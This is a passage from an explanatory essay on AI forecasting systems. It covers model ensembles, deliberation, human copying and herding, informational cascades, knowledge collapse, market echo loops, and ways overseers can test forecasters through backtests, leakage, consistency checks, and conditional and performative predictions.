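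In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in newer models. They work at Mantic, the forecasting company whose bot reached the top ten of the Metaculus Cup in 2025. They gave five models the same background research on 113 yes-or-no questions, then tried every way of combining five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. The best of the 101 combinations used two forecasts from an open model with extra training in forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

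Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score the most. The best team without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out the specially trained model lowered the score by about 0.6 points, and leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Those two gave such similar forecasts that either could easily replace the other.

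Aitchison and colleagues explain the result with an exact rule. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the average forecast. Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 away from the average of 70%, so the spread is 0.01, and the average forecast's squared error is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

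Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, since two forecasts of 70% would also have given a squared error of 0.09. A model that guesses at random adds a lot of disagreement but usually even more error. In *TimeSeek* (2026), which compared AI forecasters with prediction markets, the model whose errors least resembled the market's also did poorly on the most uncertain questions.

The ranking of the models in Mantic's study is less certain than the researchers suggest, because they chose the best combination using the same 113 questions on which they scored it and gave no margins of error. A few lucky answers could account for Grok 4's place. The general principle follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on this result.

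### Models that read one another's forecasts

A team of forecasters can also discuss a question before combining their answers. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tried a simple version of this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 202 yes-or-no questions. Each group had three members, either one of each model or three copies of the same model. The members made separate forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median.

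The researchers also varied whether all three members had the same background information or each had a different part of it. They scored the forecasts by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

| Group | Information | Log loss before reading (lower is better) | Log loss after | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
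| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, equivalent to assigning 62% instead of 61% to the outcome that occurred. Groups of copies did not improve. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it wouldn't be after a strict correction for running four tests. But when all the models had the same information, the mixed groups' change differed from the copies' by roughly 2.5 standard errors. That is fair evidence that reading a different model's reasons helps more than reading a copy's.

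The mixed groups were also more accurate before the models had read one another's work. Their first forecasts had a log loss 0.024 to 0.042 lower, even though each model appeared equally often in both kinds of group, which made the members about equally good on average. Using different models therefore seems to have helped at least as much as having them read one another's work.

The groups with divided information didn't benefit most, although the researchers had expected them to because their members had facts to share. This was probably because the information was of little use. Models that received it forecast no better at the start than models that received none.

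Even a crowd of different models may lack information that a human crowd has. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found that the combined forecast of 12 early models was about as accurate as a human crowd's, though the margin of error was wide. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models' averaged forecasts with a prediction market's, and the models' Brier score was about twice as high (lower is better). The traders could respond to news and to one another's bets, while each model answered only once.

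### Did forecasters on Metaculus copy the models?

Spiro also tested whether people had picked up the models' errors. He found 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each one, he compared the last crowd forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023 to see whether the crowd had moved towards the average forecast of his three models.

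The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts. But crowds usually move towards the truth as news comes in, and the models' forecasts often lay in the same direction. Once Spiro allowed for movement towards the actual outcome, the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the way to the models' forecast, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The variance of the crowd forecasts hadn't changed detectably either.

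This is weak evidence that people don't copy AI. If the true movement was 2.3%, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The timing is a bigger problem, because ChatGPT had been available for only about two months by February 2023 and none of the three models Spiro tested existed yet. Nobody could have copied those models' forecasts, although earlier models may have made similar mistakes.

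Metaculus users also had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. Their crowd forecast was far more accurate than the models', and because it is a kind of median, a few copiers would hardly move it. An ordinary person in 2026 who asks a chatbot about an election is probably less accurate than the chatbot and has no crowd to correct her. Spiro says the result may not apply to less expert users.

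Spiro also compared the models' average errors on five subjects with the crowd's. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, both the models and the crowd gave probabilities about 25 percentage points too high. He concludes that the models learned existing human errors from their training data. If so, when someone checks her view with a model, the model may share her bias.

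Five subjects are too few to establish this, and only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology. Some of the resemblance was also inevitable, because a run of surprising outcomes makes everyone who forecast those questions look wrong in the same direction. The correlation on later questions was −0.28, but that change could easily be due to chance. In *TimeSeek*, AI forecasters' errors overlapped only partly with the market's (the sizes of their errors had a correlation of 0.19 to 0.41), so people and models could still correct each other.

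### Agreeing on the truth or on a mistake

If the minister's analysts start using AI and their forecasts move closer together, they may all have learned something true or all have adopted the same error. By the rule for averages, their combined forecast improves only if AI reduces the average squared error of their individual forecasts by more than it reduces the spread of those forecasts.

Schoenegger and colleagues had planned to test this in their experiment with a good and a deliberately poor AI assistant. They expected the assistants to make people's forecasts more alike and the group forecast worse, but concluded that their data "do not consistently support" this. Their test measured the group's accuracy, not how similar the forecasts were. Their other results suggest the forecasts did become more alike, since people's errors varied less in both AI groups than in the control group on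 all six questions.

The results without the confusing question about the Bitcoin network are revealing. The errors below are in units of the control group's standard deviation.

| Group | Average person's error | Group error, based on medians |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Poor assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

With the good assistant, both the average person's error and the error of the group's median forecast fell. With the poor one, the average person's error also fell, but the group's error nearly doubled. The poor assistant probably stopped some people from making wild guesses, which greatly reduced the average error but had little effect on the median. It may also have pulled typical forecasts, and therefore the median, towards its own wrong numbers.

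The group with the poor assistant had the lowest error of the three when the Bitcoin question was included, so the pattern depends on the researchers' decision to exclude that question after seeing the data. Still, the pattern shows why a ministry shouldn't judge an AI system only by whether each analyst's score improves.

A larger experiment found some convergence on the truth. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included forecasting a company's earnings and working out a tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning. On some tasks, they then talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes before answering. These conversations narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, which is about a fifth of the gap without a conversation.

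The gap narrowed, even though most of the AI's arguments supported whatever the person already favoured and 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would widen. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap narrowed more when the AI mentioned a number close to the correct answer, and barely narrowed when the AI was told to be even more supportive.

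But the gap shrank by a similar amount on tasks with no correct answer, such as deciding how much money to give a stranger. Greater accuracy can't explain that part of the convergence. The experiment also compared only the averages of two groups, so it doesn't show whether people within each group became more alike.

Evidence from outside experiments is more limited. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but also more alike. Stories can't be wrong the way forecasts can, so this shows a loss of variety but not a shared error. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports simulations in which people and a language model learned from each other until nearly everyone held the same extreme view, but the simulations were much simpler than real conversations.

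Zhang cites research which found that orders for shares in companies that are hard to analyse became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Investors may have been picking up the same mistakes from the same models, or the models may have helped them all understand those companies better. Later prices could help to distinguish these explanations, because if investors had shared a mistake, prices should tend to move back once it became clear.

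## Can everyone be right to defer and the group still know less?

Everyone can be right to defer and the group can still know less if people report only their conclusions. Someone who defers to a better forecaster usually becomes more accurate, but she also stops showing other people what she knew. If everyone does this, nobody can put together the evidence that might have corrected the forecaster.

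### Nine officials and one AI

Suppose nine officials must each predict whether a ceasefire will hold until the end of the year. An AI answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. Each official also has some private evidence, such as a call with a local contact, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Assume both outcomes seemed equally likely at first, and that the mistakes of the AI and the officials are all independent of one another.

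An official whose evidence disagrees with the AI should still side with the AI, because it is right in 79% of such disagreements, as in the earlier example with the same accuracies. All nine officials therefore give the AI's answer, whatever their contacts told them. A minister who counts these nine identical votes learns nothing that the AI hadn't already told her.

| How the group decides | 9 officials | 25 officials |
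|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes with the AI | 90% right | 90% right |
| Everyone votes on private evidence alone | 90% right | 98% right |
| Someone combines the AI's answer with all the private evidence | 95% right | 99% right |

If 25 officials all defer to the AI, each official's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. No official is making a mistake by deferring, since any who voted on her own evidence instead would be wrong more often.

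The last row of the table uses the best possible rule. The AI's answer is worth about as much as the evidence of 2.6 officials, so the group should overrule it when at least three more officials have evidence against it than for it. In a group of nine, that means six or more against. In 100 questions, they would wrongly overrule about two of the AI's right answers and correct about seven of its ten wrong ones. The gain would be smaller if the officials had all spoken to the same contact, because their errors would be correlated.

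### Votes hide what probabilities reveal

Now suppose the officials give probabilities. If the AI predicts that the ceasefire will hold, an official whose private evidence supports this should give it a 95% chance, and one whose evidence points the other way should give it 79%. They all still think the AI is probably right, but anyone who knows how accurate the AI and the officials are can tell from each number which way that official's evidence pointed.

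The minister has to combine the numbers correctly, though. If six officials say 79% and three say 95%, the average is 85%, which seems to support the AI but counts its answer nine times. To count it once, she can divide each official's odds by the AI's. A forecast of 79% is odds of 27 to 7, and dividing by the AI's odds of 9 to 1 leaves 3 to 7, which is the official's own evidence. Combining the AI's answer with all nine pieces of evidence gives the ceasefire only a 41% chance of holding.

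The information is also easy to lose. It disappears if officials round both numbers to "likely", or if a cautious official with contrary evidence reports the AI's 90%. Doing so worsens her expected Brier score by only about 0.011, and a little pressure to agree with the official forecast could easily outweigh that.

### Following the people in front

The economics paper *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this problem with 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first, and she goes to A.

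The next person can work out what her tip was. Her tip cancels out his, so he goes by the 51% and picks A too. The person after him learns nothing from his choice, because he would have picked A whatever his tip was. She is in the same position as he was and makes the same choice. All 100 people end up at A, although B is almost certainly better.

If the second person had followed his own tip, everyone after him would have gone to B. By ignoring it, he harmed them, which Banerjee calls a "herd externality". Banerjee shows that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

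Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. It begins when a person does best by copying those ahead of her, whatever her own information. In their basic model, people choose one after another and toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. If each person's evidence is right with probability p, a long queue settles on the right answer with probability

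p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

For p = 0.7 this is about 75%, so a queue of a thousand officials who can see one another's votes would do only slightly better than one official alone. If they all copied an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would do much better. The AI therefore makes a group more accurate if it replaces a queue of imitators, but less accurate if it replaces 25 people who make up their minds separately.

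Bikhchandani and his co-authors also show that the people who come later can be better off if whoever goes first is slightly less accurate than they are. Suppose an AI answers before the officials do. If it is right slightly more than 70% of the time, everybody copies it and is right about 70% of the time. If it is right slightly less than 70% of the time, the first official uses her own evidence. The next one can then combine his evidence with both earlier answers, which makes him right about 78% of the time. A small improvement in the AI could therefore make most of its users less accurate. (This doesn't apply to the 90% AI, which is better than either.)

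Cascades are fragile because people who copy earlier answers add no evidence to what the first few people knew. In the ceasefire example, if two officials published evidence against the AI's answer, the next official should go back to relying on her own judgment, even if thousands of people had already voted with the AI.

The result also depends on people seeing each other choose from only a few possible actions. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a finding that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range, as forecasters do when they state exact probabilities. Governments often can't state exact probabilities in public. A neighbouring country can see that the minister didn't call up the reservists, but not whether she thought the risk of war was 12% or 25%.

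### When people also want to agree

In the examples so far, people care only about being right. Allied governments may also want to match one another, since a government that mobilises alone takes a large risk. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin study people who have both aims and see a public signal as well as their own private evidence.

Let a be the precision of the public signal and b the precision of each person's private evidence, where precision is one divided by the error variance. Let r, between 0 and 1, be how much people care about matching others. In their model, each person gives the public signal a weight of

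a / [a + (1 − r)b].

If the two sources are equally precise, someone who cares only about accuracy gives each half the weight. At r = 0.5, she gives the public signal two thirds, because everyone else can see it too. The error variance of her estimate is then 11% higher than with equal weights, and more of the error is shared by everyone. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find more generally that a wish to coordinate makes people react more strongly to public information, which makes their combined behaviour more volatile.

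Morris and Shin concluded that more precise public information can make a group worse off. Svensson (2005) replied that their model supports transparency, and his argument holds for AI forecasts in the model. Making a public signal more precise does harm there only if private evidence is more than eight times as precise as the signal. An AI forecast that is better than each person's own evidence is well outside that range, so making it more accurate would help, even though people would still give it too much weight.

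### Who would pay for the evidence?

This assumes that people have private evidence. But if an official has to spend a day tracking down her contact, she may not bother. If she only has to vote, the call is useless to her because it can't change her vote. If she gives a probability, the call improves her expected Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084. Without the AI, the call would have improved it from 0.25 to 0.21, about seven times as much. Once people stop collecting evidence, asking them for exact probabilities no longer helps.

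The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a related argument about financial markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then have no research to reflect. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough for people to profit from correcting them. An official who finds a mistake in an AI forecast, by contrast, may get nothing for it.

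In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model good decisions as needing both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. When people work on their own cases, they also add a little to general knowledge, which everyone shares and which goes out of date unless renewed. If an AI gives good advice on each case, people have less reason to do this work, so they do less of it. General knowledge then shrinks, which makes working on a case even less rewarding.

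Whether general knowledge disappears altogether depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. This is the threshold because, when general knowledge is already scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. People's actual effort also falls to a quarter at an elasticity of 4, but at 6 it falls to an eighth, which is too little to stop knowledge from shrinking further. If the elasticity is above 4, a sufficiently accurate AI eventually eliminates general knowledge, however much there was at the start. Below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower the more accurate the AI is.

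In this model, people are best off with an AI of limited accuracy, and a regulator could make them better off in the long run by adding noise to its advice. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. If the AI can also discover general knowledge itself, that knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it.

The model should not be read as a forecast. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the paper presenting it does not estimate the elasticity, and that people may put the effort they save into other work that adds to public knowledge. They cite research which found that questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The drop fits the model, but programmers may have been having the same discussions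 in private.

The model also fits forecasting imperfectly. In the model, the harmful kind of AI gives each person advice about her own case, whereas a 12% chance of war is the same for everyone who asks. Such shared information is closer to the model's "general knowledge", which encourages effort. But the worry still applies to the minister's analysts. If they stop investigating because the system forecasts better, they also stop writing reports that it or its successors might have used.

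### Do people and machines herd?

Herding means moving towards others' forecasts in a way that hides one's own information. In an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), 144 students in Zurich estimated facts such as crime figures and revised their answers several times. When the students could see other people's estimates, their answers moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate, and the students grew more confident. They were estimating facts rather than forecasting, and had no superior forecaster to follow, so the study shows how easily variety disappears but not what people lose by following a good AI.

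Paid forecasters have another reason to herd. Banerjee describes a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which people are rewarded for convincing an employer that they are right. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' summary of the result, managers copy one another to look more able. An analyst rewarded this way might report the AI's 90% even if her own evidence pointed to 79%.

Metaculus users seem to enter the existing median more often than chance would explain, which suggests that some of them copy it. But the middle half of their forecasts spans about 20 percentage points whether four people have answered or 32. That range should shrink if newcomers increasingly copied the median, though a steady share of copiers from the start could leave it unchanged.

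Language models have herded less than people in at least one experiment. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had four models play a trading game that 32 finance professionals had played in an earlier study. In one version of the game, the asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader could see earlier trades and got a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The professionals made the same trade whatever their signal in 19% of decisions, and the AI traders did so in 9%. In the other version, the asset had a 15% chance of moving to 0 or 100 and otherwise stayed at 50. Traders got signals only if it had moved, so anyone with a signal knew it had moved. In that version, the figures were 12% for the professionals and 0% for the AI traders.

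Not all of these decisions were herding. The professionals followed the majority of earlier trades in only 5 to 6% of decisions, and often went against it. The AI traders never followed the majority, partly because they ignored the earlier trades. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell, but given the earlier trades the asset was worth 83.

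When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise their profits, the models made the same trade whatever their signal in 59% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Following others was the sensible choice in most of those cases. The original AI traders had lost money by ignoring other people's information, but this had revealed their own signals to everyone else, which is the reverse of Banerjee's externality.

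The models are now old, and newer ones may use earlier trades without being told to. The game also gave the AI traders separate private signals, whereas real AI forecasters that read the same news have much less to reveal, even if none copies another.

### Prices that AI forecasters read

AI forecasters often consult prediction markets, and traders in those markets consult AI forecasters. Suppose a market gives an event a 60% chance, and an AI that has found nothing new repeats the 60%. A trader who mistakes the AI's forecast for independent evidence combines the two forecasts and gets 69%. If her trades move the price to 69%, the AI repeats that too, and another trader who makes the same mistake gets 84%. The forecast has risen 24 points, although no one has learned anything new about the event.

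*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a similar loop. People repeatedly average the views of those around them with an AI's output, while the AI keeps updating towards an average of people's views. If the AI updates slowly, its designers can choose whose views to count so that the final consensus improves in a wide range of societies, but if it updates too fast, practically no choice does this reliably. Separate AIs that each draw on people who know about a particular topic do better, and replacing them with one global system makes people's beliefs worse on at least one topic.

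An AI that reads live prices updates very fast. But the people in this model never correct for the echo and get no new evidence after the start. A market gives people a reason to correct for the echo and look for new evidence. If the price reaches 84% when the true chance is 60%, a trader who sells a ticket for 84 cents that pays one dollar if the event happens makes an average profit of 24 cents.

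AI traders can also find evidence themselves, as Preseen's system did with the Ethiopian election results. Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning implies that cheaper research should make prices more accurate, because traders can profit from correcting smaller errors. The founder who told Astral Codex Ten about his AI's profits on Kalshi said it had already made the easiest profits and that rivals with similar AIs were starting to compete with it. His account is consistent with AI traders correcting prices, but they could also be profiting from careless bettors without adding much information about the harder questions.

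A prediction market could test whether traders who see an AI forecast count the same information twice. It would publish the forecast next to the price on a random half of its questions. If the forecasts add information, prices on those questions should be more accurate than prices on the other half. If traders are double-counting, prices should be more extreme but no more accurate. Researchers could also check whether price changes caused by AI traders last or soon reverse.

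It would be harder to find out whether people still collect the facts that AI traders read. An AI can read a report from the border for a few dollars, but somebody has to go there and write it. Researchers could compare questions on which most of the evidence is already online with questions that depend on local reporting. If prices became more accurate on the well-documented questions and less accurate on the others as AI trading grew, that would suggest that AI traders were making better use of published information while people were producing less of it.

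## How can people test a forecaster they cannot match?

The minister can catch some of the system's mistakes without forecasting better than it does. She can compare its past forecasts with what happened, and she can ask it related questions to see whether the answers contradict one another. But these checks are weakest on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Thousands of questions for a small difference

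Suppose one system's probabilities typically miss the true chance by 10 percentage points and another's by 7. Their expected Brier scores then differ by about 0.005 (0.1² minus 0.07²). Luck makes the gap between their scores vary a lot from one question to the next. If that gap has a standard deviation of 0.1, the number of independent questions it takes to detect the difference is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1² / 0.005² ≈ 3,100.

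The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference between two equally good systems at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

Six or seven rounds of ForecastBench, at 500 questions a round, may not be enough, because the questions are not all independent. A stock market crash, for example, would settle many of the share-price questions at once. If the score gaps on any two questions had a correlation of only 0.01, then by the earlier formula for groups of forecasters, 3,100 questions would count as 97 independent ones, and no number of questions would count as more than 100.

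*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compared two forecasting methods on 1,077 ForecastBench questions. Their Brier scores were 0.1846 and 0.1876 (lower is better), and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0062 in favor of the first method to 0.0005 in favor of the second, so the test did not establish which was better. The first method scored 0.017 on questions from Polymarket but 0.249 on share prices, hardly better than always answering 50%. The minister therefore can't learn much from its average score about how well it forecasts wars.

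### A blind spot for disasters

Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year, but the system forecasts 0.1%. If a failure would cost €10 billion, preventing it is worth up to €100 million, but the forecast would justify spending only €10 million. This error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, to the expected Brier score. Giving a fair coin a 50.9% chance of heads would add the same amount.

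*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how average scores hide skill at rare events. A test contains 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows exactly which of the rare events will happen, but has no skill at the toss-ups, averages 0.125, where lower is better. A second forecaster has no skill at the rare events but cuts the score on toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster looks clearly better, with an average of about 0.099.

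A logarithmic score penalizes false confidence much more heavily. It penalizes the error about the dam as much as giving 50% to an event with a 58% chance. But it also heavily penalizes confident, correct forecasts when the outcome is recorded wrongly. In a simple model by Paleka and colleagues, if 1% of questions have the wrong outcome on record, a forecaster gets the best logarithmic score by never going below about 2%, however unlikely the event. A system trained on such records could learn to give every remote danger the same 2%.

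An overseer can collect all the events to which the system gave about a 0.1% chance and count how many happened. Out of 300 independent events, two or more would happen only 4% of the time if the forecasts were right, but 80% of the time if the true chance of each was 1%. The overseer could also compare the system's Brier score with that of someone who said 1% for every event, but would need about 3,800 questions to tell the two cases apart as reliably.

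Counting outcomes stops being practical for rarer disasters. Telling a chance of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000 would take about 30,000 questions. Counting also works only if the questions are alike, and a system could be right about hundreds of hopeless election candidates but wrong about dam failures.

### When the test gives away the answers

Waiting for outcomes takes months, so developers often run backtests, in which a system answers questions about past events as if they had not happened yet. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak to the system.

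The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a 2025 test made up of resolved questions includes one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been resolved by 2025 if she had died. A system that knows the date of the test can work this out without forecasting anything. In one published set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this kind of reason.

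Questions written from old news articles have a similar fault, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on multiple-choice questions from the same collection. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time without reading any news.

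Search engines also leak information about later events. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, they got articles about American politics, although few people connected the date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The search engine was probably ranking old pages using later data.

A contest on events that haven't happened yet avoids these leaks, but contestants can still gamble. For example, a contest on American politics in 2025 might require forecasts before the 2024 presidential election. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each event on the list has a chance of 2/3 if the Republican wins and 1/3 if the Democrat wins. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and expects a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who assumes a Republican victory gives every event 67%, and expects 0.22 if the Republican wins and 0.33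 if the Democrat wins. That is worse on average, at 0.28, but if another contestant gambles on the Democrat and the list is long, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

This example is adapted from Paleka and colleagues, who also quote the winner of a 2022 contest admitting to arranging answers to improve the chance of coming first. They say it isn't clear whether AI forecasters do this. A buyer can protect herself by checking results from several periods, each with its own big event, since a forecaster that gambles would have to be lucky every time.

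Some of these problems have already misled people. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), several papers in 2024 reported that language models were close to superforecasters, and critics then found small samples and leaked answers. The live contests described earlier are much better evidence. If a company offers the minister a backtest, she should ask for forecasts that it recorded before the outcomes were known.

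### Answers that contradict one another

Before the minister can score the 12% forecast, she can check whether it is consistent with the system's other answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for AI systems whose individual answers people can't judge. For example, if a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, then to be consistent it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

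If the minister asked her system five more questions, each in a separate run, it would cost her $40 at the price of $8 a run that Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten.

| Check | New questions | What the answer must be | The system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will the next six months pass without war? | 88% | 80% |
| Sequence | Will there be war in the next twelve months? | At least 12% | 9% |
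| Conditional | Will the neighbour mobilise within six months (30%)? If it does, will there be war in that time (35%)? Will both happen? | 30% × 35% = 10.5% | 6% |

Each row contains at least one wrong forecast, but the check doesn't show which. In the first row, the chances of war and no war add up to 92%. If each forecast were the price of a ticket that paid a dollar when its outcome happened, anyone could buy both for 92 cents and be certain of making eight cents.

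*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure contradictions. A forecaster failed a check if its contradiction was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The minister's first pair would narrowly fail by that standard. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better models of 2024, failed 58% of negation checks and 41% of conditional checks on questions from forecasting platforms.

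Fluri and colleagues had earlier found strong contradictions from GPT-4 in 11% of negation checks and 16% of sequence checks, which included forecasts of sports records for successive years. The figure was 59% on conditional checks, but it is not directly comparable with the negation figure, because a contradiction counted as strong if the gap exceeded four percentage points on a conditional check and 20 on a negation check. All these models are old, and current systems may well contradict themselves less.

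Consistency seems to be related to accuracy. Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested in 2024, those that did better on the conditional check tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The negation check was a poor guide, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. There were few models, and stronger models tend to be better at most tasks, which could partly explain the link. But results on a general knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, so the conditional check probably measured something more specific than general ability.

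A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. One that answered 50% to every question would pass every negation check, because its probabilities for an event and its opposite would always add up to 100%. A system that misjudged a neighbouring country's intentions could give war a 2% chance and peace 98%, and its other answers could all be consistent with that mistake.

Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily remove mistakes either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent. It did better on the checks they had used to adjust it, but it wasn't reliably more accurate. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 11% to 3%, but those between its answers to differently worded versions of the same question rose from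 12.5% to 17%. The ministry would therefore do better to write its own checks than to use published ones, which developers may have trained their systems to pass.

A system that fails a check may still be far better than the people checking it. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays at a superhuman level, but Fluri and colleagues found positions where its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69% when they rotated or mirrored the board, although neither change should affect the estimate. If the minister finds a contradiction, she should rerun the questions and look for the cause before using the 12%.

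### If she is nominated, will her party win?

Forecasts of distant or unprecedented events are hard to test because there are few or no outcomes to score. Consistency checks can still be useful, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them for questions that resolve in 2028. Conditional questions pose a further problem because a correct forecast can still be bad advice.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines asking an AI forecaster for the Democrats' chances of winning the presidency if they nominate Gavin Newsom and if they nominate Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The AI might reason that socialists do better in an economic crisis, so her nomination would suggest a crisis, for which voters would blame the Republicans. It could then give her a 90% chance and Newsom 50%, even if he would be the stronger candidate whatever the state of the economy.

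Made-up numbers show how this can happen. Take 100 possible futures, half of them with an economic crisis.

| Nominee | Crisis | No crisis | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | Wins 9 of 10 (90%) | Wins 16 of 40 (40%) | Wins 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Ocasio-Cortez | Wins 32 of 40 (80%) | Wins 3 of 10 (30%) | Wins 35 of 50 (70%) |

Newsom's chance of winning is 10 points higher than Ocasio-Cortez's, with or without a crisis. Her overall figure is higher only because the party usually nominates her in a crisis, when any Democrat would probably win. Newsom would win 65 of the 100 futures if the party nominated him in all of them, while Ocasio-Cortez would win 55 if it always nominated her.

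A party choosing its candidate needs to compare a 55% chance of winning with Ocasio-Cortez to a 65% chance with the other candidate, but scoring would favour a system that answered 70% and 50%. Ocasio-Cortez wins 70% of the time in the futures where the party nominates her, so a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. The more useful forecast of 55% has a worse expected score, 0.2325.

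Alexander suggests asking the AI for the effect of the nomination, and FutureSearch added this as a feature after seeing a draft of his post. The user gets an answer to the right question but can't check it against an outcome, because nobody sees how the other candidate would have done. If the minister asks how likely war is if she calls up the reservists, the system might give a high probability simply because ministers tend to call them up when they have alarming intelligence. Her question would have the same answer as one about the effect of the call-up if she chose by lot, as in a randomised trial, but no minister would decide that way.

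### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect what they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that predicts a patient is likely to fall ill so that doctors can prevent it. If the treatment works, a useful warning looks like a mistake in the records. A forecast can also look more accurate than it is because it influenced the outcome. Price estimates on the property website Zillow affect what houses sell for, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022).

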